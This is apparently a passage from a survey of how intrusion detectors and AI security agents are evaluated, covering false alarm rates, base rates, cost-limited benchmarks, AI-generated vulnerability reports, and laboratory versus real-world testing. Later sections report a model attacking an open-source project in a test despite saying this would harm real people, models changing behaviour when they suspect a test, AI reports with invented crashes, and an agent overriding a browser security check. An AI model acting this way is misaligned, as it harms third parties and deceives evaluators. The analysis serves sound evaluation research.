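A false alarm rate needs a stated denominator. Suppose a network carries a million packets a day in 10,000 sessions (complete connections, from start to finish), and a detector raises 10 false alarms that day. Its false alarm rate is 0.001% per packet or 0.1% per session. DARPA's goal for the systems it funded was 0.1%, and McHugh wanted the goal to specify the denominator.

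McHugh argued that the unit of analysis should be whatever body of data the detector uses to make each decision. A program that searches individual packets for suspicious text decides once per packet, while one that follows a whole login decides once per session. An attack spread over several sessions needs a larger unit. No single unit suits every detector, so McHugh suggested that each detector should report its decisions not to raise an alarm as well as its alarms. The 1998 evaluation used sessions throughout, and the 1999 evaluation didn't define a unit.

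For an agent, the unit of measurement could be an attempt, a task, a flaw or a report. If an agent scans a program 20 times and reports the same real flaw each time, it has made 20 correct reports but found one flaw. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) proposes evaluating penetration-testing agents by matching their reports to known flaws one to one and counting repeats separately.

Each CyberGym task concerns one particular flaw. As *SWE-Test* (2026) points out, a CyberGym score therefore doesn't measure the share of a program's flaws that an agent can find, and nobody knows how many flaws the program has in total.

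### Curves drawn from a single point

Lincoln Laboratory presented its results as ROC curves, which plot detection rate against false alarm rate over a range of threshold settings. But most of the 1998 systems gave only a yes or no for each session, so each had a single detection rate and a single false alarm rate, which make one point on the graph. The usual way to turn that point into a curve is to draw straight lines from it to the corner for a detector that never raises an alarm and to the corner for one that always does.

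Those lines can be misleading. If a detector catches 60% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the line implies that it could also catch 30% at 0.05%. A user could achieve that by ignoring half the alarms at random, but the detector may have no setting that does it.

Lincoln Laboratory agreed that single-point curves weren't very useful and asked the 1999 contestants for confidence scores between 0 and 1. One suggestion was that a detector that recognises an attack in four steps could report 0.25 after the first step, 0.5 after the second, and so on. McHugh called this clearly wrong. Completing a quarter of the steps doesn't mean there is a 25% chance of an attack, since the first step may be something that harmless users do routinely.

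Partial scores for agents can lead to the same mistake. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps (53%) on AISI's corporate range, but finished the whole attack in only one of ten attempts.

### False alarms per day

Lincoln Laboratory also plotted detections against false alarms per day instead of against the share of harmless events flagged. McHugh traced this practice to wordspotting in recorded speech, which the laboratory's team had worked on. Moshier, an early wordspotting researcher, explained that a military customer thought users could cope with only so many alarms in a given time. He called this "a model of the user, not a model of the incoming voice signals".

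If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, a detector that raises 10 a day at 50 kilobits per second will raise 2,000 a day at 10 megabits per second, with no change in the detector or the kind of traffic. This matters for the DARPA data because its traffic was very light. McHugh pointed out that changing the timestamps on the recorded data could produce any daily false alarm count one liked.

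The customer's concern was reasonable, though, because staff time is limited. McHugh accepted workload as a measure if evaluators state the traffic rate and their other assumptions. Evaluators who use it should count all alerts, including the correct ones, since someone has to deal with those too. If some alerts take longer to investigate than others, hours of work would be a better measure than the number of alerts.

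### The base-rate calculation

A detector with a low false alarm rate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Among a million people, the test correctly identifies 99 of the 100 who are sick but also flags about 10,000 who are healthy.

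The same calculation applies to intrusion detection. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose a network has a million events a day, 20 of them attacks, and a detector catches 99% of attacks. The table shows how much depends on the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
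|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 20 | 10 | 66% |

DARPA's target false alarm rate of 0.1% would therefore give the staff about 50 false alarms for every real one. Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Axelsson calculates that, at a false alarm rate of 0.001%, raising detection from 70% to 100% increases the share of real alarms only from 58% to 66%.

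Axelsson thought that staff would soon learn to ignore a detector that was usually wrong, even if they had time to check every alarm. No one had run experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

Critics replied that a detector doesn't have to examine every event closely. If a simple filter can safely discard all but 10,000 of the million events, a 0.1% false alarm rate on those 10,000 produces only 10 false alarms. McHugh partly accepted this but said it showed why the choice of unit mattered.

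The problem did not show up in the KDD data because 81% of the test records were attacks. If a detector caught 98% of attacks and flagged 1% of harmless records, 99.8% of its alarms on that test set would be real. At the same rates on the network in the table, only about one alarm in 500 would be real.

Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall. They warn that precision is misleading if the test has an unrealistically high share of attacks, as the KDD data did.

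Most agent benchmarks have an even higher base rate than KDD. Every task in Cybench and CyberGym contains a flaw, so the score can't show how often an agent would report a flaw in sound code. Evaluators could also test the agent on programs with no known flaw, including the repaired versions already in CyberGym, and count the flaws it reports. An expert would have to check those reports, since a repaired program may have other flaws.

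### One attempt or ten

An agent's success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. If an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task and makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Either figure could be reported as the agent's success rate, so readers need to know the number of attempts to interpret it.

Evaluators can't safely calculate the second figure from the first, however. An agent may average 10% because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, in which case ten attempts at each task would still give 10%. Most agents probably fall somewhere between the two cases, so evaluators have to run the repeated attempts and report both results.

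The right measure of success depends on the agent's job. For an attacker, one success in ten attempts is often enough, provided the failures don't alert anyone. A defender usually needs to be consistent. An agent that handles each incident correctly 90% of the time will handle ten in a row correctly only 35% of the time.

Allowing repeated attempts also requires a way to identify the successful one. A captured flag works well for this. But if an agent produces ten different vulnerability reports and only one is right, a person has to find out which.

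### Comparing agents at the same cost

Ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one, so a fair comparison also has to state the budget. In July 2026, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, compared models on an attack benchmark and a defence benchmark with limits on spending. For attack, they used 39 Cybench tasks. For defence, they used Splunk's BOTS v1, in which an agent searches recorded security logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. They ran each task three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per run. Some of the results were:

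| Model | Cybench success | Cost per Cybench solution | Cybench runs refused, of 117 | BOTS score | Cost per 1,000 BOTS points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $1.16 | 7 | 81.0% | $6.76 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | $1.45 | 0 | 73.0% | $5.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $3.18 | 5 | 93.9% | $2.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | $0.42 | 106 | 91.4% | $4.70 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | – | 117 | 88.4% | $3.52 |

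Of the five models, GPT-5.5 was the best at attack but only fourth at defence. Opus 4.8 was the best at defence, at less than half the cost per point. The Cybench scores would therefore have misled someone choosing a model to investigate incidents.

Cost per solution can also be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest because it refused most tasks almost immediately, so its runs cost very little. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol solved 87.2% of the Cybench tasks. Other conditions may also have changed between the two runs, but the earlier 9.4% solve rate clearly didn't measure how well Sol could attack.

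An average cost also doesn't show how much the last few solutions cost. Kassianik and colleagues replayed DeepSeek's runs as if the limit had been $0.80, which lowered its success rate from 86.4% to 76.1%. With the higher limit, DeepSeek solved the equivalent of four more tasks for about $18 more, or $4.60 each, roughly three times the average.

Extra spending helped less on defence, where doubling DeepSeek's limit to $4.20 raised its BOTS score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues concluded that choosing the right searches mattered more than increasing the budget. That is plausible, but the test covered just two incidents from an old public dataset, and a model that remembers an answer can give it on almost no budget. The costs also left out the time people would spend reviewing the agents' work.

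### Benchmarks that count false reports

A false vulnerability report can create far more work for a software project than it took to produce, but many benchmarks don't account for false reports. In CyberGym, an input that fails to trigger the flaw earns no credit but incurs no penalty. However, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, cites a dozen papers that report false positives or related error rates.

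*From Controlled to the Wild* recommends precision, recall and F<sub>0.5</sub>, a score that combines the two but gives precision more weight. Suppose a program has 40 known flaws. Agent A makes 25 reports, 20 of them correct, while agent B makes 150 reports, 30 of them correct. B finds more flaws, but A has a precision of 80% against B's 20%, and an F<sub>0.5</sub> of 0.71 against 0.23. Evaluators can also set a minimum precision, such as 95%, and compare how many flaws each agent finds while meeting it.

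DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws automatically, penalised wrong submissions. The organisers multiplied each challenge's points by an accuracy factor, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report on one of the competing systems. *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, reports that a system lost almost nothing at 90% accuracy, 6% of its points at 50%, and 13% at 40%. These figures fit the formula 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>, where *r* is the share of submissions that were correct. For someone who has to read the system's reports, a 6% penalty seems mild when half of its submissions are wrong.

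Software can also check the reports. *MobileCybench* (Ho, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) has 495 probes for 13 Android apps, and each probe tests whether an agent has broken a particular security rule. The best agent triggered probes in 53.8% of the apps when it acted as a malicious app on the victim's phone. Probes spare people from reading unsupported claims, but that percentage doesn't measure how many the agent made.

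### The burden on curl's maintainers

These reports have caused problems for curl, an open-source project whose software transfers data over the internet. *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, by curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), describes one AI-written report in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the crash was made up. Such reports became so common that curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports on 1 February 2026.

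Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports have since almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), he wrote that the project confirmed about 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities. The rate was similar in 2024, before AI-written reports were common, so human reporters had been wrong about as often.

The difference is that by May, reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. At the same precision, that means four to five times as many reports that aren't vulnerabilities, much as a busier network produces more false alarms. For several days in October, about 10 new reports arrived each day, as Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Assessing one takes hours or even days.

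The maintainers responded by making reports of low and medium severity public so that more people could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, but says the maintainers are overloaded and sees no way to avoid it.

In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for flaws, sent curl 45 reported vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

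| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Following the advice in the last of these would have created the flaw it warned about. The scanner's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if ordinary bugs count too. Under the contest formula above, a system would lose 62% of its points at 11% precision and almost none at 91%. Curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so it might have confirmed more of the same reports a year earlier.

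Stenberg also quotes an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The company has an interest in making unaided AI scans look expensive, but even a tenth of that labour would cost far more than the scan.

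### Comparing with a serious alternative

A score is more useful when it appears beside the score of an alternative the reader could use. Lincoln Laboratory implied that the research systems it tested were better than typical commercial products. But according to McHugh, it hadn't tested any commercial products for this comparison and had assumed that they all used very simple searches for fixed strings of text. McHugh called this "setting up a weak straw man and then demolishing him" and wanted an independent group to test commercial products by the same rules.

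A simple baseline can be valuable if it is hard to beat. Arp and colleagues showed this with KITSUNE, an intrusion detector that calculates 115 features for each packet and feeds them to a set of neural networks. They used a 119-minute recording of a wireless network of three PCs and nine smart devices during a Mirai malware infection.

The baseline used only the number of packets in the past ten seconds. It took the range containing the middle half of the counts from a period of clean traffic, extended that range at both ends by 1.5 times its width, and flagged everything outside the extended range. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the baseline caught 99.6% of the malicious packets, and KITSUNE caught 88.2%.

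The attack was unusually conspicuous, and all the harmless activity seemed to stop when it began. Like the one-byte detector, the packet counter exposed a weakness in the data. Arp and colleagues stress that the counter might not catch Mirai on a real network, and that KITSUNE might detect other attacks well. They argue that this test gave no reason to prefer the more complicated system.

For a security agent, the main alternatives are:

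| Baseline | What it can show | What would make it unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer, which feeds a program random inputs | Whether the agent finds flaws that cheap automated testing misses | The fuzzer gets much less computing time |
| Scanner, which looks for known patterns | Whether the agent's reasoning adds anything | Nobody has configured the scanner properly |
| Human experts | Whether the agent could save skilled work | The people have different tools or less time |
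| Older model | How much the new model has improved | The scaffold, budget or safeguards differ |

CyberGym is poorly suited to a comparison with fuzzers, because Google's fuzzing service originally found all of its flaws. Curl is a better test because the project already runs fuzzers continuously and uses code analysers and human reviewers. All of these had missed the five vulnerabilities that OSS Scanner found.

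Human baselines need a clear description of the people measured. Cybench's times come from the first team to solve each task in a competition, and that team was probably much faster than a typical professional. It is safest to rerun older models under the same conditions as the new one, because GPT-5.6 Sol's two Cybench scores differed by far more than most new models differ from their predecessors.

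A language model without tools is another simple baseline. Kassianik and colleagues gave several models the BOTS questions without access to the logs. GPT-5.5 scored 54.9% without the logs and 81.0% with them, while Claude Fable 5 scored 14.6% and 88.4%. Each no-tools score comes from a single run, and GPT-5.5 might have found some of the answers it remembered in the logs anyway. But the gap between each model's two scores is much stronger evidence of investigative skill for Fable 5 than for GPT-5.5, although their scores with the logs are only about seven points apart.

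## Comparing laboratory results with results on systems in use

Researchers can fix a benchmark's tasks, network, labels and baselines and still not know how a system performs on the networks and software people use. Arp and colleagues call this pitfall lab-only evaluation, and it affected intrusion detection research for years. Sommer and Paxson observed in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that researchers had published many papers on detecting attacks with machine learning, often with excellent results, but that hardly anyone ran such a detector on a working network. Most detectors in use still relied on signatures.

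### Why detectors stayed in the laboratory

Sommer and Paxson compared intrusion detection with areas where machine learning had succeeded, such as spam filtering and product recommendations. Machine learning is good at recognising things similar to what it has already seen. A spam filter trains on many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, then classifies a new message by which it resembles more. An anomaly detector usually has only normal traffic to learn from, and on a real network that traffic never includes every kind of harmless activity.

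Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection. A customer can ignore a bad book recommendation, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. The designer of a spam filter can let some spam through to avoid losing genuine messages, but neither kind of error is as harmless in intrusion detection.

Traffic also varies enormously, even on one network over a few hours, which makes "normal" traffic hard to define. Averaging over a whole day gives steadier figures, but a short attack may not show up in them.

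Operators often couldn't tell what an alarm meant. They could see that a connection was statistically unusual, but not whether it was an attack or what to do about it. The answer can depend on local rules, since heavy use of a file-sharing service might be a serious breach at a bank and routine at a university. Sommer and Paxson called this problem the semantic gap.

Sommer and Paxson also blamed poor evaluation data. The DARPA and KDD datasets were about a decade old by then, and privacy concerns kept most organisations from sharing real traffic. Finally, attackers can change their behaviour to avoid a detector. They thought this mattered less for most organisations, because evading a detector takes skill and effort, and many attackers look for easier targets.

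"Outside the Closed World" accepts that machine learning can work for intrusion detection, but advises researchers to start with a narrow task, such as detecting one kind of attack, and to explain why machine learning suits it. They should then test the system on real traffic and examine its detections, false alarms and misses by hand until they understand what it is responding to. Examining results this way would have exposed many of the shortcuts in later datasets, such as the time-to-live values in CICIDS2017. According to the paper, the most convincing evidence would come from operators who ran the system and found it useful.

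### Training on one network and testing on another

A cheaper check is to train a detector on one dataset and test it on another. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) did this with CICIDS2017 and the same institute's 2018 successor. It should have been a fairly easy test, because the two datasets share their features and types of attack. Three classifiers, all of which combine many decision trees, trained on the 2017 data and then had to separate attacks from harmless flows in the 2018 data:

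| Classifier | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that were correct | F1 | Harmless flows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 36.7% | 87.7% | 0.52 | 7.1% |
| Random forest | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.78 | 10.9% |
| XGBoost | 23.5% | 99.6% | 0.38 | 0.1% |

The last column is derived from the paper's figures for balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless flows let through.

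When Engelen and colleagues trained and tested a random forest on CICIDS2017 alone, its accuracy was 0.99. The comparison is loose because the measures and versions of the data differ, but those differences can't easily explain such a large fall. The random forest in the table has the best F1 score, but it would raise about 109,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million harmless events a day. XGBoost raises far fewer but misses three-quarters of the attacks.

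Earlier studies found even larger drops. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes one in which four classifiers were nearly perfect on the dataset they were trained on but no better than chance on three others. In another, which used data from industrial devices, F1 scores averaged over attack types fell by up to 30 points.

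A drop can have causes other than the detector learning the wrong thing. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained detectors on UNSW-NB15 and tested them on another dataset, TON_IoT, then did the reverse. Random forest was the best method within a single dataset, but its performance dropped sharply in both directions. The two datasets share only seven features, so the detectors also had less information to work with. Label errors can make the drop larger too.

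The harmless traffic, as well as the attacks, has to differ between training and testing. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) points out that an earlier study took the harmless traffic for both from the same dataset. Such a test can show whether a detector recognises unfamiliar attacks, but it gives little evidence of how many false alarms the detector would raise on an unfamiliar network.

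A detector that passes has succeeded only on a second artificial network. It could still fail on a real one, as a classifier did when Jacobs and colleagues tried it on a university campus.

### Planted flaws in real software

Most research on agents still takes place in laboratories. In their survey of penetration-testing papers, He and colleagues recorded whether each paper used capture-the-flag tasks, a simulated network or a live target. None of the 19 benchmarks they covered used a live target. But other sources now provide a fair amount of evidence on live targets.

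The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, fell between a laboratory test and real-world use. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source projects, including curl and the network analyser Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that language models could not have memorised the answers. Seven teams' systems then ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

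According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. These are combined totals, so they don't show what a buyer could expect from one system. Nobody could intervene during the run, but the organisers had supplied build tools and small test programs for feeding inputs to each project. In about two-thirds of the scored tasks, they also told the systems which recent code change to examine.

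*SoK* tested how hard the planted flaws were to find by running an ordinary fuzzer on the right test programs three times, for up to six hours each. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C code but only 4 of the 23 in Java, or 34 of 63 overall. The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, which is better evidence of what language models added than the 54 flaws the systems found in total. For 15 of those 22, however, the systems were told which code change to examine.

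*SoK* also found that passing automatic tests is weak evidence that a repair is correct. Two simple repair agents received the inputs that triggered the flaws, and two reviewers then checked every repair that passed the tests. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 repairs from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some repairs stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions instead of correcting its cause.

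The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, and *SoK*, published six months later, counts 25 flaws in ten projects, 12 of them repaired. *SoK*'s analysis is not fully independent, because its researchers include members of several finalist teams and of the contest contractor that coordinated the reports to the projects' maintainers. Nobody knows how many other real flaws the code contained, so a detection rate can't be calculated from the 25.

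DARPA then paid the finalists to use their systems on software already in use. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, by the time this phase ended in March 2026. Unlike the contest results, that count doesn't show what the systems did without help.

### Agents and professionals on a university network

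Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested agents on a university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines and was in everyday use. Ten security professionals and several agents looked for vulnerabilities, starting with a student's level of access. The professionals had up to ten hours each, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of the longest agent runs.

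The main agent was ARTEMIS, which Lin and colleagues had built themselves. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises and hands out work to others, and a separate component checks findings before submission. The researchers ran it once with GPT-5 throughout and once with a mixture of models, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI. They scored each valid finding for its severity and technical difficulty:

| Participant | Reports | Valid | Total score |
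|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, but third by number of valid findings. The overall ranking depends partly on the scoring formula, which rewards difficult exploits more than a normal penetration test would.

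The professionals' reports were much more reliable. Only 2 of their 71 were invalid, compared with 7 of 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one case ARTEMIS reported a successful login with a default password because the server answered "200 OK", but the server had only returned the login page again.

ARTEMIS was also poor with graphical interfaces, and it missed a way to take control of some Windows machines that eight of the ten professionals found. In another case, working from the command line was an advantage. Six professionals found a flaw in one management server, but none found the same flaw in an older server because their browsers refused to load its outdated page. Both versions of ARTEMIS ignored the browser's security check and broke into the older server.

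The agents found flaws without human help, but people watched them, and a researcher could stop a run at any time. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The result therefore shows how well ARTEMIS could find and exploit flaws on a real network, but not whether it could avoid being caught. The IT staff helped the researchers check the reports, but nobody knows how many flaws none of the participants found.

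One run per version on one network is also a small sample, but it is stronger evidence about that network than a capture-the-flag score would be. The models tested are now well behind the best available.

### Unknown flaws found by frontier models

The largest numbers of reported vulnerabilities come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos models to search for them. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by June. Outsiders can't check most of these findings because the partners were searching their own code.

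Anthropic also keeps a public record of what it has found in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analysed it in November. VulnCheck, a security company, also tracked entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The counts differ enormously:

| What VulnCheck counted | Number | Why it is hard to interpret |
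|---|---|---|
| Findings in Anthropic's record | 37,966 | Includes 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic withdrew |
| Findings made public | 7,349 | Finders usually delay publication to allow time for a repair |
| CVE entries that credit Anthropic | 442 | Many real flaws never receive an entry |
| Findings marked as fixed | 217 | Depends on maintainers' time and on someone updating the record |
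| CVE entries known to have been exploited | 2 | Attackers never use most real flaws |

None of these figures is the number of real vulnerabilities the models found. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are true, but VulnCheck questions how Anthropic handled duplicates and withdrawn findings. If the percentage is right, the models found tens of thousands of real flaws, most of which no outsider has confirmed.

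The 217 fixes are probably a large underestimate. Only about 0.6% of the findings are marked as fixed, but maintainers have to write or accept each fix, and they are already struggling with the volume of reports. There are also twice as many CVE entries as recorded fixes. Projects usually publish an entry once a fix is available, so the record may well be missing some fixes.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked VulnCheck's analysis against Anthropic's figures and concluded that some of the criticism was justified and some rested on a misreading. It also noted that the public record omits any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products.

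Attackers have exploited at least one of the reported flaws, which confirms that finding. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS*, reported that they were using a critical flaw in Rejetto HFS, a file-sharing program, to get past the login and run their own code. A person worked with the model on that discovery, and people at Anthropic and its partners choose targets and handle reports throughout the project. The counts don't separate their contribution from the models'.

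### Why a flawed benchmark doesn't settle the question

When researchers discredited the DARPA and KDD scores, little other evidence remained that anomaly detectors worked well. But if every CyberGym score were thrown out, the evidence for agents would still include the unplanted flaws from DARPA's contest, the break-ins on the university network and hundreds of CVE entries. A fault in a benchmark is therefore a reason to distrust its percentage, but not to conclude that agents can't find vulnerabilities.

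The obstacles Sommer and Paxson described also matter less for this work. An agent that finds a flaw can supply an input that crashes the program, which gives a maintainer far more information than an unexplained alarm. Errors do an attacker little harm as long as nobody notices them.

However, those obstacles still apply to agents that watch for attacks. Such an agent has to pick out rare attacks from varied traffic, and someone has to deal with its false alarms. The contest, the university test and Project Glasswing measured how well agents find flaws, not how well they spot intruders, which is what the DARPA and KDD datasets were for.

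Finding real flaws in systems in use doesn't validate an agent's benchmark score, because part of its score on CyberGym, for example, may still come from hints or leaked answers. A list of discoveries also can't show how often agents succeed, because companies are more likely to announce a discovery than a month of scanning that found nothing.

### When a score is too low

He and colleagues conclude that capture-the-flag tests tend to overestimate what agents can do in practice. But the university study shows several ways a test can underestimate an agent.

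A weak scaffold can make a test underestimate a model. With both agents running GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of Cybench tasks and the simpler CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference of about one task. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent scored 19.4. Lin and colleagues think that ARTEMIS adds planning and persistence, which short tasks on a single machine hardly require. Someone who had tested GPT-5 only with CyAgent would have badly underestimated it on the network, and could not have foreseen this from the Cybench results.

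Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after just under two hours, while ARTEMIS ran for the full ten hours. Claude Code found nothing because it refused the task, but its underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4, did much of the work in the version of ARTEMIS that came second. GPT-5.6 Sol's first Cybench score also mostly reflected refusals.

ARTEMIS missed four flaws that professionals had found. When Lin and colleagues gave it hints of varying strength, it found each flaw at least once. It apparently had the technical skill to exploit the flaws but did not recognise where they were, so an attacker who already knew roughly where to look might get better results from the agent than it achieved without hints.

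DARPA's contest had similar problems. Two of the strongest systems stopped working partway through, and a software bug kept another from submitting most of its repairs. The winning system allowed 30 minutes for each repair, but compiling Wireshark took most of that time, so the system failed to repair a flaw that one of its components could repair under laboratory conditions. *SoK* estimates that a reliable system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

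How much this matters depends on what the score is for. A company choosing an agent to test its own network should count crashes and refusals as failures, because it would encounter them in use too. Someone judging whether a model is dangerous needs to know what a determined attacker could get it to do with better tools, a larger budget and a way around its refusals. For that purpose, a low score from a default set-up is weak evidence of safety.

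Failure in a small number of attempts is weak evidence that an agent cannot complete an attack. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt. An evaluator who runs it 20 times will see no successes about 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>). An attacker who runs it 100 times will succeed at least once more than 99% of the time.

### When the model notices the test

Evaluation awareness makes the problem of relying only on laboratory results harder to solve. If a language model can recognise a test, it may behave differently there than in use, even if the test environment is an exact copy of a real network. The detectors of 1999 could not recognise test traffic and change their behaviour in response.

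Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The evaluation did not test security skill, so the figure doesn't show that any of the model's security scores were wrong. The model may also have considered the possibility without being convinced of it or acting on it.

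Anthropic tried to measure whether the model acted on its awareness of being tested. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's investigators examined signals inside the model during automated tests of its behaviour. In 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, those signals linked this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how those choices would have differed if the model had believed the situation was real.

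A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in which an agent in an AISI test attacked an open-source project. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so its stated belief that the targets were simulated can't fully explain the attacks.

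Recognizing that a task is a test often doesn't distort a model's score on security skill. Any capable model can tell that a capture-the-flag task is an exercise, just as a human competitor can, and it may try just as hard. The score becomes misleading if the model holds back because it thinks a high score would have consequences, or if it looks for the answers because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Recognition is more likely to distort tests of restraint, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test might not do so otherwise.

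Evaluators could measure the effect by giving a model the same task in two forms, one that openly looks like a test and one that resembles ordinary work, with the same tools and budget. They would need to check that the model is less likely to identify the second version as a test. A clear difference in the results would show that the score depends on whether the model identifies the task as a test. If there were no difference, evaluators would still want results from real use, since the model might have identified both versions as tests.

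## Deciding whether to repair, replace or retire a flawed benchmark

Showing that a benchmark is faulty doesn't stop people from using it. McHugh criticised the DARPA evaluations in 2000, and in 2003 Mahoney and Chan showed that a detector reading one byte per packet could do well on the 1999 data. Researchers were still publishing results on KDD data in October 2026. Some of the reasons for this continued use also apply to agent benchmarks.

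### How the datasets outlived their critics

The early critiques mainly persuaded security researchers. In a 2007 letter to the newsletter KDnuggets, *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful*, Brugger reported that many of them would reject any paper based only on the DARPA data. But data-mining researchers, whose field had run the KDD contest, were still using it. Brugger asked all researchers to stop, asked the websites that hosted the KDD data to post a warning, and asked reviewers to mark down or reject papers that relied on it alone. He overstated one finding by writing that all the malicious packets had one of two time-to-live values, which was true of only some attacks, but his advice didn't depend on this.

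Further work on the DARPA data's faults was hard to publish. Brugger and Chow tested the data with Snort, a signature-based detector, but reviewers at security conferences weren't interested. One reviewer wrote that the paper would have had some value five years earlier, "but not much now". Security researchers considered the matter settled, so they had little reason to publish evidence that might have persuaded researchers in other fields.

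The KDD data remained popular for at least another decade. *A Taxonomy of Network Threats and the Effect of Current Datasets* (2018) found that it was the preferred dataset for detectors published between 2008 and 2018. Its use then seems to have fallen at the leading security conferences. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) examined 45 papers from those conferences between 2020 and 2023. Three used NSL-KDD, the cleaned-up version of the data, and one used the original. *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review of methods that learn from a few examples, counts one use of NSL-KDD and 11 of CIC-IDS2017.

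These surveys cover different kinds of work, so they don't show a year-by-year trend. Goldschmidt and Chudá attribute their low counts partly to stricter reviewing at the leading conferences. Elsewhere, *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Parlanti and Catania, 2025), a review of 44 papers, still lists NSL-KDD among three widely used datasets. On 27 October 2026, *A temporal-evolving adaptive learning framework with integrated explainable AI* (Hemachandran and Anand, 2026) reported 99.73% accuracy on the KDD data.

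### Why researchers kept using them

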